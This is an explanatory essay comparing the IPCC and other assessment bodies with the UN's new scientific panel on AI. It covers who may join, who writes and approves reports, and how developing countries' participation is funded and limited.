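# Should a scientific assessment body for AI be open to all countries, and who would pay for developing countries to take part?

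## What is an IPCC-style body, and what can "open to all countries" mean?

An assessment body is a standing institution that reviews existing research on a subject for governments and does no research of its own. The best-known one is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme set up in 1988. Every few years its authors review the published literature and report what scientists know about climate change, how certain they are, and what different responses would probably do. They do not tell governments which response to choose. The IPCC (2024) describes this as being relevant to policy without prescribing it.

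Other fields have borrowed the IPCC's design. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, lists an existing biodiversity platform, negotiations over a body for chemicals and waste, and plans for one on drug-resistant infections (the "AMR" of the title). AI is a recent candidate. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). People had often compared the panel to the IPCC even before its members took their seats, as Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) note in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*.

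Should a scientific assessment body for AI let every country join, as the IPCC does, or begin with the few states that build most of the technology? If every country may join, who would pay for developing countries to take part? (The UN classes some states as developing, though no single agreed list exists.) Countries with the right to attend meetings still need money for travel, and the scientists who write such reports usually work unpaid.

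### How the IPCC works

The members of the IPCC are governments. Any state that belongs to the UN or the WMO may take part, and 195 are members. Their representatives meet in a plenary at least once a year, attended by hundreds of officials and experts. According to the IPCC, the plenary decides the budget and work programme, agrees the scope and outline of each report, and elects the people who run the work.

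The IPCC does nearly all of this by consensus, so a seat mostly gives a country the right to object. Formally, Tuvalu's objection counts as much as China's. Hughes, who has studied the IPCC since 2008, points out that delegates have to accommodate every strongly held objection anyone raises. When they cannot, the rules let them explain the differing views and, on request, record them.

For each assessment cycle (the seventh began in July 2023), the plenary elects a Bureau, currently 34 people, who give scientific direction and choose the authors. The IPCC pays none of them, and its rules call for regional balance among them. Technical support units, small offices of five to ten staff, do much of the practical work. Although members are formally equal, Hughes reports that nearly all of this support has historically been based in the institutions of the rich-country co-chairs, whose research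 networks and view of the science have dominated the reports as a result.

Hundreds of scientists write the reports as volunteers. Governments, the Bureau and observer organisations (non-profit and international bodies that the plenary has admitted to its meetings) nominate candidates. For the sixth assessment, governments and observers nominated 2,858 people and the IPCC picked 721, according to Adam Standring's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme's *Participation* (2022). The selectors look first for people who can cover the topics in the outline, then weigh region, gender and previous IPCC experience. Each chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

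Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments on a second. The authors answer each of these comments in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the answers (IPCC, 2024). Governments then comment once more, on the short Summary for Policymakers, the part that ministers and journalists read.

How much control governments have over the wording depends on the text. The IPCC's *Preparing Reports* distinguishes three levels of endorsement. Delegates "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, discussing and agreeing it line by line. They "adopt" the synthesis report section by section, and they "accept" the long underlying reports without negotiating the text. The authors also attend the approval session and, according to Live Science, can veto any wording they consider inaccurate. So governments can soften or delete sentences in the summary, but in principle they cannot insert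 false ones.

The members of an IPCC-style body are governments. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve the summaries. The UN Panel has been compared to the IPCC, but it does not fit this description because its members serve as individual experts, not as government representatives.

### Membership, authorship and approval

People who want an AI body to be "open to all countries" may mean different things. Some mean universal membership, where every state may join and vote, whatever its wealth or the size of its AI industry. Others want scientists from every part of the world to write the reports. Still others want every government to have a say on the wording before a report is published. The IPCC has some of each, which is probably why people confuse the three.

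A country's scientists can take part in the IPCC even when its government does not. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other organisations, in a memorandum that the Federal Register published as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC is not a treaty and has no exit procedure, so a government leaves by no longer attending. The US government had already stopped attending, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. It missed the plenary in Hangzhou in March 2025, its first absence since 1988, and the next one in Lima, and it nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. American scientists joined through other channels. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors with US affiliations across the three main reports, and universities and philanthropies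 have been raising money for their travel.

The IPCC's website still listed 195 member countries in June 2026, so the United States remains a member, though its government does not take part. American scientists help to write the reports, but as things stand their government will have no influence on the final wording, because only the delegates in the room approve the text. Universal membership allows every country to take part, but some may not, and a poor country may be absent for reasons that have nothing to do with hostility to the body.

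A body can also deliberately exclude people from approval while letting them take part in other ways. Hughes reports that environmental groups and business lobbies could intervene during line-by-line approval in the IPCC's first two assessment cycles. The IPCC curtailed these interventions after people at a 1995 session saw the Global Climate Coalition, a US-based industry group, interacting with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that appeared to slow the meeting down. Observers may still nominate authors and send in review comments.

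A country's membership can affect which of its scientists become IPCC authors. The IPCC sends its call for authors through an office in each member government (the "national focal point") and through observer organisations. Some focal points forward every application they receive. Others make their own selection first, and Standring notes that officials may ask whether a scientist is likely to agree with government policy. Joining therefore gives a government some influence over which of its scientists the IPCC hears about. A scientist whose government is uninterested or hostile needs another sponsor. Americans found one partly because the United States has many rich universities. A climate scientist in a country with two universities would find it harder to get a sponsor.

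### Three existing bodies compared

The two other models that come up most often in discussions of AI are the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which dates from 2012, and the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly created in 1955. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which grew out of an expert workshop on what kind of body AI needs.

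| | Which governments belong | Whose experts write | Who approves the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IPCC** | Any member of the UN or WMO; 195 at present | Volunteers whom governments, observers and the Bureau nominate and the Bureau selects | All governments present, line by line for the summary |
| **IPBES** | Member governments, in a structure close to the IPCC's | Expert teams that form for each assessment, under a 25-member expert panel; they also use Indigenous and local knowledge | Member governments, for the summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC |
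| **UNSCEAR** | 31 states; the General Assembly decides on new ones | Scientists from the member states | No government approval; governments supply data and comment on drafts |

UNSCEAR is the closed model, and an AI body that started small would need similar rules for admitting new states. It began with 15 members, according to Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and had 27 members and four observer countries when its chair presented its report to a United Nations committee in 2018. It now has 31 members, equal to the 27 members and four observers combined. The UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation* (2019) fixed the procedure for admission. A state may express interest at any time, but the Secretary-General passes the list of interested states to the Assembly only once every ten years, next in 2027. Each state on the list then sends one scientist as an observer. In the fourth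 year the Assembly decides whether to admit the state, after taking the committee's advice on how far it has really participated. A state that missed the 2017 list by a few months would, if admitted, become a full member around 2031.

The resolution cites cost as a reason for caution about enlarging UNSCEAR. New members bring a proportional rise in running costs, including travel, and the Assembly will allow further increases in membership only after a full review of the finances and a suitable strengthening of the secretariat.

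Even this committee is partly open. Any state can send it data, the resolution invites it to consult scientists from interested countries outside the membership, and it reports directly to the General Assembly, where every UN member sits. Pouget and colleagues think the arrangement works partly because radiation science is relatively stable and the committee avoids safety standards and the technology's economic benefits. They doubt it would suit AI, where the science moves fast and money and security are involved from the start. They seem right about government buy-in, but a small committee might still write the better report.

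IPBES authors may use an unusually wide range of evidence, including government reports and other material that has not been peer reviewed, and the knowledge of Indigenous and local communities. Pouget and colleagues judge that this flexibility has made its work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy. The US order of January 2026 covered IPBES and the IPCC but not UNSCEAR. The order gives no reasons for individual bodies, so UNSCEAR's omission is weak evidence in favour of small memberships, especially as climate and biodiversity are more sensitive subjects in Washington than radiation doses.

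### Legitimacy and credibility

Arguments about openness usually rest on claims about legitimacy or credibility, which need separate treatment. Legitimacy is whether governments and publics accept a body as fair and entitled to speak. Credibility is whether people believe its scientific findings are sound.

Standring reports an IPCC contributor's view that half a dozen white European men could write a perfectly good report on any aspect of climate change, but that it would have a fraction of the impact because nobody would regard it as representative. This is one person's opinion, but the contributor makes the case for wide authorship more bluntly than official documents do. Wide authorship can also make a report more credible, because scientists from different places ask different questions and notice different gaps.

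Universal membership and government approval mainly affect legitimacy. The chapter *Governmental approval* quotes Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair, who told a UN summit in 2009 that because all governments had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents". But the chapter also finds that governments may in some cases help to make the reports irrelevant to policy. Approval can hurt credibility too. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

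UNSCEAR looks like the opposite case, with few members and a high scientific reputation. The UN General Assembly cites statements by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the World Health Organization that nobody could develop or maintain radiation safety standards without the committee's work. (A resolution commending a UN committee is a friendly witness, but these two agencies do use the findings.)

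### How far the climate comparison holds

People propose the IPCC as a model for AI because it seems to have worked. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common scientific basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, and Velasco and colleagues credit later reports with doing the same for the Paris Agreement. Proponents hope that agreement on facts will come before agreement on action for AI too. Pouget and colleagues make a weaker claim, that shared scientific understanding has been necessary for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation but does not guarantee it.

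The comparison with the IPCC is weakest on evidence. IPCC authors assess published literature, which anyone with a library subscription can check. Much of the most current evidence about advanced AI, such as test results, records of use and observed harms, belongs to the companies that build the systems, which guard it for commercial reasons. Universal membership does not solve this. A plenary of 195 governments could unanimously ask for a company's test results and still not get them, unless the company volunteered them or a government with legal power over it acted. Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect company data and remove confidential information before passing it on.

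Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, which is tolerable in climate science because the basic physics doesn't change. AI researchers often publish important work outside peer review because peer review is too slow for them, so a body that waited for journal publication would start writing with outdated evidence. The UN Panel has to report every year. Velasco and colleagues conclude that AI needs faster reporting and a mix of academic and industry expertise that the older panels have not fully developed.

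## Which countries take part in the AI assessments that exist today?

In 2024, 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them. These counts come from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a 39-member expert body that the UN Secretary-General brought together in October 2023 to recommend how countries should cooperate on AI.

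The choice of initiatives partly determined these figures. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and of the G20, the Council of Europe's talks on an AI treaty, ministerial statements by the G7 and by the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from two AI safety summits, at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. Since one was a G7 statement, only the G7 countries could be party to all seven. The experts excluded a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI, which nearly every government supported. In effect, they counted groups that choose their own members, and most countries belonged to none of them.

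Signing a declaration is also a much smaller step than helping to assess the science. Only two of the seven initiatives, the Global Partnership and the Bletchley summit, have much assessment work connected to them. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) grew out of a December 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United States objected at first, and the partnership that opened in June 2020 was less ambitious. Its 15 founding members were the European Union and 14 countries, including the United States. Its experts worked in groups on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and the OECD provided the secretariat. A country that wanted to join had to endorse the OECD's AI principles, and the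 existing members decided whether to admit it.

The Global Partnership on AI grew to 29 members. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI programme, which brought in the OECD countries that had stayed out and raised the total to 44. Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore took part without being OECD members. Senegal was the only African country in the partnership, and China was not a member.

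GPAI's experts published reports on particular projects but never a regular assessment of the whole field, so GPAI is poor evidence of how well a small body would assess AI. It is better evidence of whether a small body gains members over time. Four years after GPAI opened, more than three quarters of UN members had still not joined, and many of its newest members had come in through the OECD merger rather than by applying. A body that starts small and admits only countries that share its principles may stay fairly small.

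### The International AI Safety Report

After hosting the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, to chair a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks). His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, nine days before the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel.

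Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the first full edition 30 countries each nominated a representative, as did the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The countries were:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **Latin America:** Brazil, Chile and Mexico
- **Asia and the Middle East:** China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
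- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States

The countries advising on the report are the 28 that had signed the Bletchley declaration, plus Mexico and New Zealand. So the UK largely settled the membership when it chose which countries to invite to a summit. The list includes the United States and China, and it is less dominated by rich countries than GPAI's. Still, only 12 of the 30 belong to the Group of 77 and China, a UN negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries.

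The advisory panel comments on drafts but does not approve them. Bengio and the writing team have the final say on content, so no government can remove a finding or delay publication. The UK government funds the work, and its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, runs the secretariat. A country that nominates a panel member can read and dispute drafts before publication, but it does not get the vote on budget and scope that IPCC members have. The UK could also end the project by withdrawing its funding, though it has not done so.

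More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and editorial control and the source of funding stayed the same. However, TIME reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the new edition, and Bengio confirmed this. The UK, China and the European Union continued to support it. Publication went ahead because it did not require American consent. At an IPCC approval session, a delegation that disliked the text could have contested it for days.

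### How the UN chose its Panel

As a remedy, the advisory body that counted the 118 absent countries proposed an independent scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance open to every state. The UN General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025 and set out their rules in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Their work covers only non-military AI.

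The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to balance the membership by region and gender, and to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs. Candidates and members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their independence.

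Anyone with the right expertise could apply, but the work was unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union (the UN's telecoms agency), UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates (Guterres, 2026, *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). Guterres put forward his 40 names on 4 February 2026. About one applicant in 65 got a place, compared with about one in four for the IPCC's sixth assessment.

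Unlike IPCC authors, candidates for the UN Panel could apply without a sponsor, which helps scientists whose governments are hostile or disorganised. Governments kept a smaller role. They could nominate people, and the Assembly told the Secretary-General to give those nominations "due consideration".

Iran declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and according to Tech Policy Press, in *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion*, other governments quietly agreed. Taken literally, Iran's position would have effectively given governments seats on the panel. The Group of 77 (2026), by contrast, had asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based process with regional and academic diversity, and welcomed the resulting list.

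### The 40 members

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives each person's nationality and a short biography. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. The table sorts them by the regional groups the UN uses for its elections. It counts the United States with the Western group, although the country formally belongs to none.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Countries with a member | UN member states in the group |
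|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 | 13 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 9 | 54 |
| Africa | 8 | 8 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| **Total** | **40** | **37** | **193** |

Nearly half the Western states have a national on the Panel, compared with about one in seven African states and one in eight in Latin America and the Caribbean. The Panel is more evenly spread across countries than AI research, but it is tilted towards the West relative to the UN's membership. Of its 40 members, 19 come from the Group of 77 and China, which make up about two thirds of the UN. Four come from states that the UN classes as least developed: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Senegal and Uganda. None comes from a Pacific island state.

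Nationality is also an imperfect guide to where members work. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America (Luxembourg, ETH Zurich, Princeton and Dalhousie in Canada), and two work at African universities, in Pretoria and Kampala. Of the other two, one leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya and one runs a company that advises governments. The members from Iran and from Saint Kitts and Nevis are both professors in the United States. Only two members are American, but eight hold posts at American universities, counting Maria Ressa, the Filipina journalist who co-chairs the Panel and also teaches at Columbia. Princeton and ETH Zurich have both reached the limit of two members per affiliation.

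An opinion piece, Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, argues from this that the Panel includes people who have moved abroad but leaves out their countries' institutions. Its author, an expert in nuclear techniques who once worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that more than two thirds of the members come from the global North or hold a second nationality there. The UN's list doesn't record second nationalities, and by first nationality the share is closer to half. The point about where members work is better supported, since about 24 of the 40 work in Europe, North America, Australia, Israel, Japan or South Korea.

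It's less clear how much harm this does. A Nigerian computer scientist in Canada may know a great deal about how AI is likely to affect Nigeria, and probably has more time and equipment for research than a colleague in Lagos. But appointing that person does little for Nigerian universities and brings the Nigerian government no closer to the Panel. Unpaid work probably also favours people whose employers can spare them, and these employers are more often in rich countries. This is a guess, because the UN has not published figures on how many people from each region withdrew or didn't apply for that reason.

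Members who serve "in a personal capacity" can still have ties to a government or a company. The member from Japan chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Cabinet Office. Other members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine objected to him at the appointment meeting over a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly's rules call for disclosure of such ties but don't bar people who have them. A ban would have excluded many of the people who know most about how companies build and use AI.

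### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly appointed the AI Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, and it filled two posts on a UN oversight body that way at the same meeting. But the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Panel, which it called an overreach of the UN's mandate.

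The Assembly voted on all 40 names together. Ukraine supported the Panel's creation but objected to one member, so it abstained on the whole list. Mexico's representative regretted that anyone had called a vote on the list. Governments had one chance to approve or reject a finished list, whereas in the IPCC they elect the people who make the selection.

The votes and abstentions total 121, so 72 of the 193 member states, or 37 per cent, took no position.

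States often miss votes in the Assembly, but turnout for the AI Panel was unusually low even compared with routine business. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2026) keeps a table of the session's resolutions. Among the recorded votes it lists from mid-December 2025 to 20 May 2026, the lowest turnout was 129 states, on a budget question in April. In March, 152 states took a position on the resolution for an International Coffee Day, and many of the December votes drew about 180.

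The UN's press release gives totals and names only the four states that did not vote in favour. An article in Envoy describes who was missing, based on the colours on the Assembly's voting display. Small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent, while almost all of Europe, North America and the richer Asian countries voted. This is one observer's account, in an article written to argue a point, and it contains no counts by region. If it is roughly right, most of the 72 states that cast no vote were members of the Group of 77. Only about 60 UN members are outside the bloc, so nearly half of the bloc would have cast no vote on a list that its spokesperson had welcomed minutes earlier.

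It seems doubtful that the absences show quiet dissatisfaction, as the article argues on the grounds that diplomats rarely stay away by accident. Uruguay welcomed the appointments on behalf of the entire Group of 77, and a government that disliked the list could have abstained, as Tunisia did. More ordinary causes could also explain the absences. A small island state may have only a few diplomats in New York to cover every meeting, and they have little reason to attend an appointment that usually passes without a vote.

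Debt may also explain some of the absences. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state loses its vote when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two years. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit. Some of the 72 may have been unable to vote even if their diplomats were in the room, but nobody appears to have published how many. The reasons for absence matter for an AI body because a shortage of staff or money calls for a different remedy from political opposition.

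### Who came to Geneva

Governments discuss the Panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly also created in 2025. Its first full session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with over 60 ministers among more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

So at least 42 more countries sent someone to Geneva than took a position in New York five months earlier, which makes a boycott by poorer countries look even less likely. But the two events are not directly comparable. The Dialogue's date was fixed months in advance, and it took place back to back with a large AI summit of the International Telecommunication Union, which many delegations would have attended anyway. A state in arrears could still take part. Attending also cost some countries very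 little, since a delegation may be one diplomat from a mission already in Geneva. The figure of 163 shows that most governments want to be present when others discuss AI, but not how many spoke or sent anyone who works on the subject.

Participants in the Dialogue discussed gaps in computing power, data and skills between rich and poor countries, and the need for poorer countries to be able to develop and govern AI as well as use it. Its two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the summary, so governments did not negotiate it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will have to consult governments on common understandings about priorities for AI governance. Those negotiations will concern policy, and the Panel's scientific findings will only inform them.

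The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. It released the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French. Five days gave small ministries little time to read a report on seven broad subjects, from the economy to child safety, especially if their officials work in Arabic or Spanish. Governments with their own AI experts could arrive with a considered view of the findings, while those without them would mostly have had to rely on the summary.

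Governments had no formal part in the text. The Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the secretariat supports the Panel but does not direct the science. At the appointment meeting, the UK's representative urged the members to agree among themselves on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then publish the procedures. In the IPCC, the plenary of governments makes such rules.

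The Assembly kept two ways of influencing the Panel. The Panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, must update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views in an interactive session. The Assembly may also decide whether the Panel should continue, and on what terms, when it reviews its wider agreement on digital cooperation in the session that begins in September 2027. This could happen well before the members' appointments end in February 2029.

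The UN Panel can therefore include experts from any country, but governments have no seats on it. A government that dislikes a finding can raise it with the co-chairs at one of those sessions, or argue during the review that the Assembly should dissolve the Panel or change its mandate.

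## Why give every government a seat?

UN member states negotiated the rules of the UN Panel during the first eight months of 2025, in talks run by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández. The states disagreed about whether governments should have a formal part in the panel. The Group of 77 wanted a body built like the IPCC. Richer states wanted independent experts and largely got their way.

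In February 2025 the Group of 77 asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC". Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau with a fair regional balance, and independent scientists would do the work. In March the Group said that the Panel had to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility, and that this required defined roles for states and experts. It rejected the selection committee that the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) had suggested, because states would elect the bureau themselves.

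Tony Oweke negotiated for the bloc and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says developing countries wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and more involvement in nominating experts. He says the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. A plenary and an elected bureau are more than a tenuous link, so the Group may have lowered its demands during the talks, or Oweke may remember them as milder than they were.

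### What the negotiators dropped

| Text (2025) | Who would choose the experts | Governments' continuing role |
|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee, from open nominations | None in the Panel; the Global Dialogue could suggest topics |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 | A 40-member Advisory Committee, elected by the General Assembly, would contribute to reports |
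| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20, half of them nominated by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A Plenary on AI would meet twice a year and give the Panel its views |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General would recommend 40, considering nominations from states and others; the Assembly would appoint them | One session a year with the Assembly |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | As in June, but with no mention of states' nominations | Up to two sessions a year |
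| Resolution, 26 August | As in June, with states' nominations restored | Up to two sessions a year |

The May draft came closest to the Group's request. Under that draft, the Plenary on AI would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly and would have elected the ten state nominees on the appointment committee (CADE, *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). Less than three weeks later, the co-facilitators removed both the plenary and the committee (CADE, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025).

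Neither side of the argument liked the June draft. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (Global Partners Digital, 2025) called it more "state-centric" than the May version because it dropped the independent appointment committee. The Group of 77 and China said they could not support the June draft. Digital rights campaigners had little opportunity to press their case. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that the organisers invited civil society, universities and industry only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

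On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent out the fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline, in this case 1 p.m. the next day. A government presumably objected, because the text that the Assembly adopted almost six weeks later was different. The July draft limited how many members could share an affiliation, and the final text also limited how many could share a nationality. Under the July draft, one large country could have supplied many members from different universities.

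The Group of 77 joined the consensus in August but said that nobody should mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities. It had asked for a meaningful part in nominations and "a strong intergovernmental framework", among other things. At the same meeting Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the UN record.

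### What makes an assessment influential

The Group's language about legitimacy and credibility resembles that of researchers who study why governments act on some scientific reports and ignore others. Cash, Clark and colleagues argued in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to use science in policy are more likely to work when they raise the salience (relevance to users' decisions), credibility and legitimacy of the information together.

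These three qualities can conflict. Admitting more governments may make a body seem fairer to diplomats but less trustworthy to scientists, and a body made up of only the best researchers may give sound answers to questions that no ministry is asking. Each quality also seems to have a minimum level, below which strength in the other two does little good. Audiences also differ in their judgments, so an arrangement that seems independent to people in Copenhagen may seem foreign to people in Kampala.

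A larger Harvard-led project compared assessments on climate, water and biodiversity to understand why some had considerable influence and others very little. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, the introduction to the project's book, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) say they first defined influence as leading governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have adopted. This is very hard to observe, since nobody knows what a government would have done without the report. *Evaluating the impacts of global environmental assessments* adds that researchers have no widely accepted procedure for comparing how assessments perform. The evidence for the arguments below therefore comes mostly from case studies and mostly from environmental policy.

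### Would governments trust findings they helped to produce?

A government may doubt a finding because another country's scientists produced it. Clark and colleagues describe a long tradition in international relations research which holds that states suspect each other of spreading information to gain an advantage, and suspect powerful states of using science to manipulate weaker ones. On this view, scientific reports matter least when security or economic interests are at stake, as they are with AI. If an official in Dhaka reads that models anyone can download and modify are dangerous, she may reasonably wonder whether the authors' countries would gain from restricting such models.

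In *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, the political scientist Frank Biermann found that the early global assessments had limited influence in India, partly because many Indian experts and officials regarded them as the work of the North. He later wrote a chapter on India, "Whose Experts?", for the Harvard project's book. As the title suggests, the dispute was largely about which scientists took part, and less about which diplomats did.

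Every UN member could join the IPCC from 1988, but few developing countries took an active part in its first years, and those that did complained that rich countries dominated the work. In 1989 the IPCC set up a Special Committee on the Participation of Developing Countries, chaired by Jean Ripert of France. The committee blamed the low participation on too little information, poor communication, too few trained people, weak institutions and lack of money.

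Universal membership alone had not made the IPCC trusted. But because the complaining governments were members, they could complain formally, and the IPCC had to respond. Dissatisfied scientists with no government behind them would probably have found it easier to give up than to get a committee set up. This seems a better argument for giving governments seats than the claim that people believe what they have signed.

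Expert seats can also give a government a sense of ownership. In June 2026 the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) said it was "very proud" that an Emirati, Tuka AlHanai, was serving on the UN Panel. The statement was a diplomatic courtesy, but a government proud of a report's author is less likely to dismiss the report as foreign. However, 156 UN members have no national on the Panel. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers who are also meant to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

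The United States is evidence against the idea that approval creates lasting trust. American delegations approved IPCC summaries for more than three decades before their government stopped sending them. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN that warnings about AI, like those about climate change, were vastly overblown, as reported in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*. Approval binds at most the administration that gives it, and governments that already accept the science are more likely to take part.

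### Would excluded governments ignore the report or back a rival?

In December 1990 the UN General Assembly placed the negotiations on a climate convention under its own authority rather than the IPCC's, partly because many developing countries thought the IPCC was too much a Northern body to host them. Those countries didn't set up a rival scientific panel, though, and the negotiators kept using the IPCC's reports.

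Something similar has arguably happened with AI. The Assembly created the UN Panel while the International AI Safety Report was already running. The two are hardly rivals, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. But most countries had no say in the report, and they supported a second assessment in the Assembly, where they have votes.

China's example weakens the argument, because it had a place in both and still promoted a project of its own. When the Assembly created the Panel, China's representative pointed to its World AI Conference of July 2025, where it had proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, according to Rahimi-Midani. Including a large country doesn't stop it from building something it can lead. A small country usually can't afford to build anything, so if it is excluded, the likelier result is that nobody in its government reads the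 report. This does less visible damage than a rival body would, but it matters if the aim is for most governments to share an account of the facts.

### Would an assessment miss local harms and uses?

Around 1990, American officials estimated that India's rice fields gave off roughly 38 million tonnes of methane a year, largely by extrapolating from measurements in other countries. Indian scientists measured their own fields in 1991 and found about 4 million. Reviewers in rich countries had no particular reason to question the American estimate, but India did, because it could have affected the country's obligations under a climate treaty.

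An assessment can also put poorer countries at a disadvantage even if all its figures are correct, through what it leaves out, how it frames the problem or which method it uses. An AI report that defines its subject as the most powerful models may cover chatbots in detail and say little about the cheap software that a poor country's tax office buys. According to Oweke, industry money also skews AI research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. Assessments based on this research will be skewed in the same way.

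The Group of 77 asked in February 2025 that the Panel be able to commission studies, particularly where developing countries lacked knowledge. The co-facilitators' elements paper would similarly have let the Panel initiate research on gaps in countries' capacity. The zero draft, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), still gave the Panel the job of identifying such gaps, along with biases in models. The final resolution limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". So if nobody has studied how a medical chatbot performs in Amharic, the Ethiopian member can point this out but can't have the Panel study it.

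A plenary of governments might have insisted on a research budget or put neglected subjects into the outline of each report. But officials may not know AI's harms best, and sometimes their own ministries cause them, for example with faulty software that decides who gets welfare payments. Article 19, a freedom of expression group, published the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), which asked for safeguards against both corporate capture and state dominance, and for meaningful participation by affected communities.

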